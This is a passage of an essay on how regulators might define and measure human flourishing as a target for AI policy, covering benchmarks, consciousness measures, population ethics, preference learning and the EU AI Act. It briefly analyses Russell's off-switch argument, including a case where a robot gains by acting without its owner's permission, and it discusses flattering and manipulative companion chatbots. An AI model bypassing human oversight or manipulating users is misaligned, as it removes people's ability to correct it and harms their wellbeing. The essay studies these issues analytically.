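Every list of what makes up flourishing reflects the views of the people who wrote it. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing, alongside family, work and education, but doesn't include it in his six domains. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh, citing research by Barna, a company that studies religion. Gloo, where several of them work, describes itself in *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs* as a technology platform for the faith ecosystem. Without the faith dimension, the o3 model would have scored 78 on the benchmark instead of 72.

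Gloo has since scored the same models against explicitly Christian criteria. Every model's total fell, and the average faith score dropped by 30 points, compared with 6 for health. Criteria written by a Buddhist or a secular humanist could produce a different drop. The result shows that the models' answers do not reflect one particular view of a good life, and only people who hold that view would consider this a defect.

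Governments can write partial lists too. One indicator in Bhutan's cultural domain concerns driglam namzha, a traditional code of dress and conduct. The government made the code compulsory in 1989, during a campaign for cultural unity, and around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were expelled in the years that followed. A survey of people still in Bhutan cannot measure what the refugees lost. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese rules require generative AI to follow "core socialist values".

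Defenders of lists can fairly reply that researchers with different theories keep arriving at much the same central items. Health, relationships and meaning are on nearly all their lists, and the Global Flourishing Study finds that people in very different countries value VanderWeele's domains. Most disagreement is about less central items. For instance, Carnegie UK, a foundation that works on collective well-being, includes democratic well-being, which none of VanderWeele's questions covers. Choosing happiness alone does not avoid the problem either, because someone still has to decide that happiness is the only item on the list.

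The capability approach also gives regulators a way to handle contested items. A regulator could protect the freedom to practise a religion, which believers and atheists can both support, without giving people a lower score for having no faith. This works less well for character or meaning, where an unused opportunity seems to be worth little.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users and communities decide what flourishing means. A person could ask a chatbot to hold them to their long-term goals or simply to follow instructions. Many institutions would share oversight so that no company or ministry could define the good life for everyone. This approach is attractive for designers but less useful to a regulator that must hold every company to one standard, unless the regulator sets minimum standards for the few goods that nearly everyone accepts and leaves the rest to users.

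### Who sets the weights

Even people who agree on a list can disagree about how much each item matters. Equal weighting is also a judgment about this. Giving Bhutan's nine domains equal weight makes time use count as much as health. If the designers had split health into two domains, physical and mental, health would have counted twice as much as time use.

Weights can also change how products rank. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues counted every conversation equally in their main results, so benchmarks with more measures had more influence. When they weighted each benchmark equally instead, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth on avoiding harmful behaviour and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed last.

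That pattern suggests that regulators can act without settling the argument over weights when every reasonable set of weights leads to the same decision. If reasonable weights lead to different decisions, the choice is political, and elected officials should make it openly. Publishing the separate scores without a total does not avoid that choice. Somebody still has to weigh the scores to reach a decision, and if they do not state their weights, nobody can check how they did it.

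A pluralist can accept Layard and De Neve's point that one set of weights could be correct only if there were a single underlying goal. Courts weigh privacy against public safety without a common unit, and people can judge a ruling by its reasons and its consistency with earlier rulings. The drawback of this approach is that two careful regulators may reach different decisions on the same evidence.

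### Good answers and better lives

Neither of the two AI benchmarks measures whether anyone flourishes. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would take a long-term study. The users in ImpactBench are not real people. A model could give the widower excellent advice every evening for a year about seeing his brother, and he could stay at home talking to the model instead of visiting him.

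The scores can also change for reasons unrelated to users. Between December 2025 and June 2026, GPT-5.1's accuracy on Gloo's factual questions about character fell from 83 to 37 per cent. Gloo says models tend to do badly on these questions, which come from a standard test, and it plans to improve the questions. It also could not rule out that the models marking the replies had changed in the meantime. In ImpactBench, the model that judged the conversations was also one of the ten being tested.

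The best defence of such tests is that they are inexpensive and can be run before people use a model. Car makers likewise get useful information from crash dummies before anyone drives the car. But engineers trust dummies because they have compared dummy results with real injuries. Flourishing benchmarks need a similar comparison between a model's score and what happens to the people who use it.

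*Optimising for Flourishing* describes a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People given the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with face-to-face contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. This supports counting flattery against a model, though three weeks is short and few trials include a group that uses no chatbot. Laukkonen and colleagues want longer studies that record whether users gain skills and independence or become dependent on the system. Until then, they suggest tracking early signs, such as whether users can later do a task alone after the AI has helped them with it.

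A regulator could do something similar with the companion app by asking both groups in the trial VanderWeele's twelve questions instead of one. It could then see whether the app raised happiness while damaging relationships. But testing several domains makes a false alarm more likely than using a single measure. If a harmless app has a 5 per cent chance of appearing harmful in each of six domains, and these errors are independent, it has about a one-in-four chance of appearing harmful in at least one. The regulator can demand stronger evidence in each domain, but it will then miss more real harm unless it recruits more people.

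## Raising consciousness

Happiness, friendship and meaning can exist only where someone is conscious, that is, where someone has experiences such as pain, warmth or boredom. Some people therefore want to increase consciousness itself. They may want more consciousness, meaning more conscious beings, living longer and in more places, or better consciousness, meaning more awareness, wisdom or maturity in people who already exist. Each aim might be achieved without the other, the first through a Mars colony, for example, and the second through a meditation class.

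### More consciousness

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of more consciousness. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. He told xAI's staff that the merger would speed up humanity's progress in understanding the universe and "extending the light of consciousness to the stars", according to the transcript in Gizmodo's *‘We’ll Find the Remnants of Ancient Alien Civilizations’*. SpaceX used nearly the same phrase in its mission statement when it filed to sell shares to the public on 20 May, as Lichtenberg reported in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026).

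By September 2025 Musk had also called AI "a de facto neurotransmitter tonnage maximizer", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion*. Neurotransmitters are the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Musk's reasoning seems to be that people pay for AI that stimulates their brains, so an AI that didn't could not afford its computing power. An AI that planned far ahead would maximise the tonnage across the "future light cone", everything that a signal sent now could ever reach, and would therefore "care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". Gizmodo interprets the tonnage as a poetic name for consciousness, satisfaction or meaningful life. Taken literally, it is a weight of chemicals that nerve cells also release to signal pain.

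The case for more consciousness rests on the claim that morality depends on experience. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark both accept this claim in the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019). Harari has asked people who think consciousness is irrelevant what is wrong with torture if it is only particles moving one way rather than another. If nothing matters unless someone experiences it, a universe without conscious beings contains nothing good.

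Human extinction would then be much worse than the deaths alone. Tegmark compares a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second would kill only 80 million more, but it would also prevent all future lives, perhaps for billions of years. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be insurance against that loss.

This is a good argument for keeping consciousness in existence, but a weaker one for increasing the amount of it, because something can be necessary for everything good without being good in itself, and consciousness is also necessary for pain.

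The mission also lacks an indicator. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes mass to orbit, the total weight of payload launched in a given period, as a key indicator of the company's capacity. This measure does not distinguish satellites from astronauts, though it may be a sensible way to track a launch business.

### Better consciousness

In 2018 Harari proposed that people invest as much money and time in exploring and developing human consciousness as they invest in improving AI. He worried that companies and governments were learning to manipulate people's feelings, and that people who do not understand their own minds are easy to manipulate. For example, someone who already distrusts immigrants will readily believe an invented story about immigrant crime, and a system that has detected this bias can supply one.

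In *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls more broadly for a culture of consciousness that "values and cultivates the mental states of its members" ethically and on the basis of evidence. He draws mainly on more than 500 reports of "pure awareness", a state in which meditators are awake but have no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. Tom Clark's review, *The Quality of Consciousness*, lists some of the practices Metzinger wants society to consider, including secular meditation in schools and the safe use of psychedelic drugs. It is unclear how the reports support this programme. Schöllhorn-Gaar's *Pure Consciousness and Bewusstseinskultur* (2026) questions whether an experience without content can be the foundation of a culture, and concludes that this is a lasting challenge for Metzinger.

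An example in Fink's *The Concept of a Bewusstseinskultur* (2018) makes a better case for paying attention to experience. A surgeon can choose between two drugs that both paralyse the patient. One also makes the patient unconscious, while the other only prevents memories from forming. Patients behave the same after either drug, but those given the second may have felt every cut. Most people would condemn a surgeon who chose the second drug. A life-satisfaction survey would find no difference between the two groups, because neither remembers the operation.

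Better consciousness might also improve people's choices about everything else. If the widower noticed that he opens the companion app whenever he feels guilty about his brother, he could decide what to do about it. People with different theories of well-being could all welcome this. A hedonist would expect him to get better at finding what makes him happy, a desire theorist would expect his desires to be better informed, and many objective lists include self-knowledge.

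A regulator would still need evidence that awareness can be taught and that it helps. In 2022, Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported the results of MYRIAD, a British trial of mindfulness lessons involving more than 8,000 pupils in 85 schools. Mindfulness here means paying attention to present experience without judging it. After a year, the lessons had done no more than ordinary teaching to reduce the risk of depression or improve well-being. Most pupils had hardly practised at home, so the trial is better evidence about compulsory lessons, which are what a government is most able to provide, than about committed meditation.

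### Measuring the amount

The most ambitious measure of how conscious a system is is called phi, and it comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that, as a whole, it constrains its own past and future states more than its separate parts do. In outline, someone would calculate phi as follows.

1. Work out how every possible state of the system leads to its next state.
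2. Divide the system into parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and measure how much this changes.
3. Repeat for every possible division, and find the one that makes the least difference. Phi is the size of that difference.
4. Do the same for every subset of the system's elements, because the theory assigns consciousness only to the subset with the most phi.

The third step alone makes the calculation impossible for a brain. A system of *n* elements can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. For ten elements, that is 511. For the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, it is about 4 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have devised approximations, but Pedro Mediano and colleagues found in 2019 that several of these behave very differently from one another, even on small simulated networks.

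Even if regulators could measure phi, it would be a strange target. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a simple network of logic gates could have more phi than a human brain without doing anything intelligent. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of such gates would be conscious. A regulator told to maximise phi might therefore do best by funding the construction of these grids.

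The perturbational complexity index is more practical, and doctors have tested it on patients. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced it in 2013. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the brain, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads. Software converts the response into a grid of ones and zeros showing which areas were active at each moment, then compresses the grid like a computer file. If the response stays in one place or is the same everywhere, the grid compresses well and the score is low. If the response is widespread and varied, the grid compresses poorly and the score is closer to 1.

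In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set a clinical threshold using 150 people whose state was known because they could report their experiences, either at the time or after waking. A score of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error. The team then tested patients with minimal signs of consciousness, and 36 of 38 scored above the threshold. Nine of 43 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware, also scored above it.

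Those nine patients may have been conscious with no way to show it, so the index could be very valuable to them. But it was designed to detect whether someone is conscious, so a patient in agony should also pass the threshold. Nobody has shown that a healthy person who scores 0.6 has a better life than one who scores 0.5.

There may be no single scale for such an index to measure. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argue that conscious states differ in several respects, including what a person can experience and what they can do with the experience. A vivid dreamer may see a detailed world but be unable to reason about it. A drowsy patient may answer simple questions but notice very little. Neither is clearly more conscious, just as a person with better lungs is not clearly healthier overall than a person with better eyesight. Bayne, Hohwy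 and Owen also doubt that being conscious of more things makes someone more conscious. If they are right, a regulator could record several features of consciousness, but would need weights to combine them into a single index.

AI makes the counting harder. Musk wants to launch AI satellites by the thousand, and whether they would extend consciousness or only computation depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Under integrated information theory, ordinary digital computers have almost no phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, however intelligently they behave. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) combines many theories in one probability model. The resulting probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories the user trusts and how they interpret the evidence. These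 figures illustrate how much the assumptions matter and are not estimates of the true probability. Chandaria and colleagues also note that even if an AI system were conscious, it would be unclear whether to count one subject per model, per machine or per conversation.

### Measuring development

Psychologists have also tried to measure how mature a person's outlook is. Jane Loevinger's sentence completion test, first published in 1970, gives people 36 unfinished sentences, such as "Rules are…" and "Raising a family…". Trained scorers compare each ending with examples in a manual and place the person at a stage of ego development, Loevinger's term for how people make sense of themselves and others. The stages run from impulsive, through conformist and conscientious, to autonomous and integrated. Someone who writes that rules are to be obeyed will score lower than someone who writes that rules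 are necessary but sometimes conflict.

Loevinger designed the test to study personality and warned against equating a high stage with good adjustment. Later studies have generally found little relationship between ego stage and happiness. Scores also rise somewhat with verbal intelligence, so a regulator who rewarded schools for high scores might be rewarding them for admitting articulate children.

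Mindfulness questionnaires are quicker. On the Mindful Attention Awareness Scale, which Kirk Brown and Richard Ryan published in 2003, people rate how often they have each of 15 experiences, such as doing things without paying attention. People with high scores tend to report better moods, but a possible cause of well-being is not a measure of it. The answers also depend on how well people observe themselves. Someone who takes up meditation may notice for the first time how often their mind wanders, and score lower. Scores can also vary in ways the designers presumably did not intend. Barbara Leigh and colleagues found in 2005 that students who drank and smoked more tended to score higher on another mindfulness questionnaire.

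### Suffering and the size of the total

Increasing the amount of consciousness without regard to what it feels like could be a catastrophe. If more consciousness were good in itself, modern farming would be one of humanity's greatest achievements, because farmers raise more than 70 billion chickens a year and most scientists who study the question think birds are conscious. But Harari thinks that industrially farmed cows and chickens may be the most miserable creatures that have ever existed. In a later lecture, *The Politics of Consciousness*, he defines consciousness as the capacity to suffer.

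An advocate of more consciousness can answer by counting good experiences as positive and bad ones as negative. The target then becomes total well-being, which is close to the hedonist's sum except that the regulator can also raise it by creating new people. Harari doubts that anyone can do this arithmetic. If eating an ice cream scored one point and killing someone scored minus a million, it would be right to kill someone so that 1,000,001 people could have ice cream. He thinks it is a mistake to treat experiences as quantities at all, although he accepts that people sometimes have to compare them.

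Even if wellbeing can be added up across people, the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ranking outcomes by the total leads to what he called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 90 points each, have a total of 900 billion points. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one point each, have a total of 1,000 billion. The second world therefore counts as better, although everyone in it is much worse off than anyone in the first.

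Rejecting totals does not remove the problem, because Parfit could reach much the same place by small steps that each look like an improvement.

| Population | Total, in billions of points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 90 | 900 | 90 |
| The same people, plus 10 billion others at 40 | 1,300 | 65 |
| 20 billion people at 70 | 1,400 | 70 |

Adding the second group harms nobody, and its members are glad to be alive. Moving everyone to 70 then makes the population more equal and raises the total and the average. Someone who accepts both steps as improvements, and who thinks that two improvements in a row make a world better than the original, has to prefer 20 billion people at 70 to 10 billion at 90. Repeating the steps eventually leads to an enormous population at one point each.

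Every known way to avoid the repugnant conclusion has a drawback. A regulator who maximised the average would count it as a loss when a couple had a child with a life worth 80 in a world that averaged 90. A regulator who scored each life by how far it was above or below some minimum, such as 20, would count the birth of a person at 15 as a loss, though that person is glad to exist. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, partly because people are bad at imagining numbers as large as a trillion. In 2021 a group of 29 researchers, some of whom reject the conclusion, agreed that a theory need not avoid it to be acceptable.

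This matters for policy when a target rewards births, as Musk's far-sighted AI would. A ministry that tried to increase total wellbeing would have a reason to encourage births even when each extra child made life worse for everyone else, as long as the child's life added more wellbeing than the others lost. The ministry would also need to know the score at which a life stops being worth living, which the 0-to-10 life-satisfaction scale does not specify.

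### Grading minds

Aiming for better consciousness avoids these population problems, but it requires someone to decide whose consciousness is better. Harari says in his lecture that he would judge any theory of consciousness partly by whether it could help to measure suffering. He also warns that a scale of consciousness would almost inevitably become a hierarchy. He argues that modern democracies give everyone an equal vote because they assume that people have a similar capacity to feel, whatever their intelligence. A finding that some people feel less could undermine that assumption even if the finding were wrong, as nineteenth-century racial theories were.

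There are other reasons for equal votes, such as protecting everyone from being ruled without a say, but the danger is real. Even John Stuart Mill, a defender of liberty, proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes. An official could propose the same for people who score high on a test of ego development, and people who value obedience to parents or tradition would probably score near the bottom.

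A state that promotes inner development is likely to favour some religions over others. Many of the techniques for it come from Buddhist or Hindu practice, and Bhutan's index asks people how often they pray, meditate and think about karma. In the 1970s several public schools in New Jersey taught Transcendental Meditation as a secular subject. Pupils received their mantras at a ceremony with offerings and a Sanskrit chant, and in 1979 a federal appeals court ruled that the course violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. Removing the ceremony helps, but a Christian parent may still object to a lesson that treats the self as an illusion.

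Metzinger's policy proposal avoids most of this by permitting an experience without requiring it. In Luminous's *Thomas Metzinger on why we need a “culture of consciousness”* (2025), a podcast interview, he suggests a ten-year trial in which healthy adults could take psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, at most twice a year in a protected setting. They would first have a psychiatric examination, and would pay for insurance against lasting harm. Scientists would report after five years and again after ten, and the government could stop the trial if psychiatric emergencies proved more common than expected. The plan is careful and allows for revision, but its stopping rule concerns harm, and he does not say what result would show that participants' consciousness had improved. He also expects many people to be uninterested, including the roughly 35 per cent who, according to research he cites,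 do not care about questions of meaning and are content not to.

### Protecting the conditions for reflection

A regulator could accept that awareness is valuable and still refuse to grade it. Fink reaches a similar position by considering why a society might be unable to rank experiences. People can experience the same surroundings differently and value the same experience differently. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, also change what a person values, so people can't know beforehand whether they will be glad of them. Fink concludes that strong regulation is justified for the causes of experiences that nearly everyone finds bad, such as hunger and panic, and that for other experiences society should help people make their own decisions and cope with the results.

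For the companion app, this might mean rules about the product that require no judgement of the widower's maturity. The regulator could forbid messages designed to pull him back after he has closed the app, and require an easy way to set a time limit. It could then ask users whether the time they spent on the app matched what they had intended. An app would score badly if most of its users regularly meant to stop at ten and were still talking at midnight. The indicator compares each person's behaviour with their own plan, so the regulator does not have to decide how anyone should spend an evening.

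Harari suggests going further, with a small window on the screen that shows viewers how a video is affecting their levels of fear, anger or hatred, much as a food label shows sugar and fat. Viewers could then decide whether to continue. The comparison with food is imperfect, because a manufacturer can measure the sugar in a biscuit without knowing who will eat it, whereas this label would need continuous data from the viewer's brain or body. Harari also fears systems that know people better than they know themselves, and this window would have to be such a system. He wants these tools to serve the individual and not a company or government, but someone would have to enforce that. A time limit protects attention less precisely but requires much less data about the viewer.

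These protections also leave people free to ignore them. The widower could set no limit, understand exactly why he prefers the app to his brother, and keep talking to it every night. A regulator who protected only the conditions for reflection would not object, even if the widower never became wiser or happier.

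## Naming no single good: preferences, harm limits and public choice

A regulator who protects only the conditions for reflection no longer judges how well the widower's life is going. Many people would consider this restraint proper, because citizens disagree about happiness, virtue and God, and an official who takes a side uses public power to impose it on everyone else. Several other proposals with the same restraint would have the regulator give people what they want, prevent harm and leave benefit to them, protect their power to pursue whatever goals they have, or let them choose the target themselves. None of these requires the regulator to name a single good, but someone still has to make value judgements to apply them, often in a definition or parameter that few members of the public will read.

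### What people would pay

Most regulators who try to satisfy preferences do so through cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate each person's willingness to pay, the most money that person would give up to get something. They add up these amounts for everyone who gains from a policy, subtract the losses of everyone else, and favour the policy if the result is positive. They do not ask why people want things, so £50 that someone would pay to see an opera counts the same as £50 that someone would pay to gamble.

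The method gives more influence to people with more money. Suppose a town has room for one drone landing pad and must choose between two streets. A man on one street has an income of £500,000 a year and would pay £2,000 a year to have wine delivered within the hour. A housebound woman on the other has an income of £10,000 and would pay £400 a year for reliable deliveries of insulin, which is all she can spare. By this method the pad is worth five times as much on his street, so he gets it, though he would barely miss it and she could end up in hospital without it.

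An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's pound. The weight depends on how fast extra money loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a pound is worth fifty times as much to the woman as to the man, who has fifty times her income. Her £400 then counts as £20,000 of his money, and she gets the pad. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an elasticity of 1 but cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. In closer cases, the result depends on which elasticity the analyst uses. If she would pay only £10, that counts as £500 at an elasticity of 1 and she doesn't get the pad, but at 1.5 it counts as about £3,500 and she does.

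In 2023 the US budget office added weights of this kind to Circular A-4, its guidance for regulators on cost-benefit analysis. The economist Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, had advised against them as a reviewer. Viscusi accepts that extra money is generally worth less to a person as they get richer, but thinks the evidence is much less clear for comparisons between people. Regulators also already help the poor by using one average value for preventing a death instead of the smaller sum that poor workers would pay for their own safety. For workers at the tenth percentile of income, the average is 1.9 times their own figure. Viscusi recommends that agencies report gains and losses by income group without weighting them. The budget office withdrew the revised guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according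 to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Viscusi's point about average values is a fair warning against correcting for poverty twice. It also suggests that regulators reject pure willingness to pay when lives are at stake, presumably because nobody wants to defend spending less to save a cleaner's life than a banker's. Leaving out the weights is still a value judgement, because it assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone.

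### Machines that serve preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants machines to serve people's preferences without measuring them in money. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from what people do.

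A robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants is safer because it has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a household robot has a plan that its owner would value at +10 with a probability of 60 per cent and at −10 with a probability of 40 per cent. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot instead proposes the plan and leaves the switch within reach, the owner will stop the plan only when it is bad, and the expected value rises to 6. This result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner vetoed half of all plans at random, the expected value of asking would fall to 1, and the robot would do better to act without permission.

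To learn preferences from behaviour, a designer must also assume something about how rational people are. AI researchers often assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose that, before he stopped visiting his brother, the widower chose the companion app over a visit on 73 per cent of evenings. The formula fits if he valued the app one unit more than the visit and β was 1. It fits equally well if he valued the app two units more and β was ½, or if he valued the visit one unit more and β was −1, meaning he tended to choose what he liked less.

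*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a designer cannot rule out the last kind of explanation even by favouring simpler ones. The widower's friends might say that he really preferred his brother and kept giving in to the app. To build that into the machine, the designer needs a view about which of his choices are mistakes. Russell is inclined to give little or no weight to people's wishes for others to suffer. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement about preferences, which the machine could not learn by observing them.

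Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed correcting people's wishes before satisfying them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred would want box B if he knew more. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they want to be. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed.

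Fred's case is easy because he lacks only one fact. A monk and a stockbroker who thought for a thousand years might come to agree or disagree more, and the result might depend on which arguments they heard first. Someone would have to choose the order of the arguments and decide how much agreement is enough and whose wishes to start from. A regulator could not check the result, since nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation.

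### Adapted preferences

People also learn to want what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on this, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, who drew up the list of central capabilities, gives the example of Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them to skilled work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were.

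The problem differs slightly from the one adaptation causes for happiness measures. Jayamma could be exhausted and unhappy, and say so honestly, yet not want a job she had never thought of as open to women. A regulator who aimed only to satisfy preferences would find nothing to correct. Using willingness to pay makes this worse, because her low wage also limits what she could pay for anything better.

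A defender can reply that only informed preferences count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps when people change their minds because they have learned something, but not when they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Jayamma may know exactly what the men earn, so her preference may already be informed. A regulator who calls it defective needs a view about what she is owed, such as Nussbaum's list.

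The same difficulty arises when a product changes what its users want. An AI system that serves the widower's current preferences could succeed by making him easier to please. Designers would have to decide which changes of preference are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that nobody has found an obvious way to do so. Adding up his preferences at different ages does not help much, because someone would still have to decide how to weigh his past preferences at 40 against his future ones at 80.

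They therefore propose replacing preferences as the target. They argue that values are more basic, because people form preferences by weighing reasons and values, and that values sometimes conflict in a way that leaves no complete ranking of options to satisfy. They also point out that companies already train chatbots on something other than preferences, since raters usually say whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not what they want for their own lives. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, as a good assistant or tutor does, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

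This would work well for the companion app, because most people have some idea of what a good companion does, and few think a good one would discourage a lonely man from seeing his family. But a standard for companions is still an account of the good, though limited to one part of life. Adopting the proposal therefore means giving up the claim to neutrality, and the result depends largely on who negotiates the standards.

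### Preventing suffering and extinction

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper suggested replacing the goal of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with a more modest one, the least avoidable suffering for all. He thought that people have a direct duty to help those who suffer but no similar duty to make a contented person happier, and that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain. He also argued on political grounds that people who disagree about the ideal society can agree to fight hunger and disease, and that rulers who set out to make everyone happy tend to force their own idea of happiness on others.

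In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so using the weapon would prevent all future suffering. A ruler whose only aim was to minimise suffering would therefore have a duty to use it, and would become what Smart called a "benevolent world-exploder".

Popper can answer part of this objection, because he offered his rule as a guide to public policy alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and killing everyone would violate both. Others might add death to the list of harms. But if nobody foresees, feels or mourns a death, the natural explanation of why it is bad is that the rest of that life would have contained something good. A regulator who counts such a death as a harm has then accepted that lives contain benefits worth protecting, even if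 the law does not say what they are.

Preventing extinction is an attractive goal for regulators. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Humanity either survives or it does not, and almost everyone wants it to. A Catholic, a hedonist and a follower of Popper can all support a rule against extinction risks without agreeing on what makes survival good.

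A regulator would have to target the probability of extinction rather than extinction itself, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Critch and Krueger offer a rough estimate for natural causes. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so a standard rule for events that have never happened gives (0 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 1 per cent, as an upper estimate for the next century. AI has no comparable record, so a regulator would depend on contested forecasts and on proxies such as a model's ability to design a pathogen. A limit on extinction risk also leaves nearly every other question about what benefits humanity unanswered. A future in which everyone survives but is bored and dependent on machines would meet the limit. Critch and Krueger do not claim that survival is all that matters, or even that it should override other ethical priorities.

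### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the largest experiment in regulating AI by its harms. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work or in schools. It sets conditions for high-risk uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, but most AI systems face no specific rules.

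Legislators have already amended the Act and changed its timetable. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply only from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

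The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and postpone the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them.

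The Act's central concept is risk, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act has no separate definition of harm. Its preamble says only that harm may be material or immaterial, and may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. A regulator comparing severities therefore needs some way to weigh, for example, a broken leg against an unfair exam mark.

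Suppose a companion app pleads with the widower whenever he tries to log off. To decide whether the ban on manipulation applies, a regulator following the European Commission's *Recital 29* would ask whether the pleading seriously distorts his behaviour and impairs his free choice, and whether it is likely to cause significant harm, particularly to his health or finances. If he loses his evenings with his brother to the app but stays healthy and solvent, the ban might not apply. When the law was still a draft, *Identifying harm in manipulative artificial intelligence practices* warned that the harm requirement could leave people with little protection, and that a legal definition would help but would be hard to write.

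### Whether harm can be defined without benefit

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. That excludes a fair defeat in business or love, which sets a person back without wronging them. A court using this definition would still have to compare better and worse lives, because it has to know which interests count.

The first article of the AI Act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, lists health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, as things to protect. This is a short objective list that leaves out friendship and achievement. *Beyond the individual* argues that regulators also need to count harm to society as a whole. For example, a society in which nobody trusts video recordings could be worse off even if no single person could show a loss. The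 paper proposes tools borrowed from environmental law, such as compulsory impact assessments open to public comment.

A partial list like the Act's is enough for faulty brakes, but not when a product affects goods outside the list, as the companion app does, or when preventing harm means giving up a benefit. Suppose a diagnostic system misses ten cancers that doctors would have found but finds fifty that they would have missed. A regulator who considers only harm sees ten injured patients and may withdraw the system. If the regulator argues instead that withdrawing it would harm the other fifty, they are counting a failure to help as harm, and a rule meant only to limit harm now also requires benefit.

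### Counting people's options

A more technical proposal is to protect people's power to reach their goals, whatever those goals are. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed such an objective for AI systems. The AI uses the following steps to calculate how many different goals people could achieve, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants.

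1. List the goals a person might have. Each is an event, such as being at the seaside on Sunday.
2. For each goal, estimate the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for what they know, the mistakes they make and what other people are likely to do.
3. Square each chance, add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is the person's power in bits.
4. Combine everyone's power into one figure in which the least powerful people count most.
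5. Add up these figures over time, counting later moments slightly less and penalising large swings.

Squaring the chances rewards reliability, as a few cases show.

| What the person can choose between | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two outcomes, each certain if chosen | 2 | 1 bit |
| Eight outcomes, each certain if chosen | 8 | 3 bits |
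| Eight outcomes, each with a 50 per cent chance if chosen | 2 | 1 bit |

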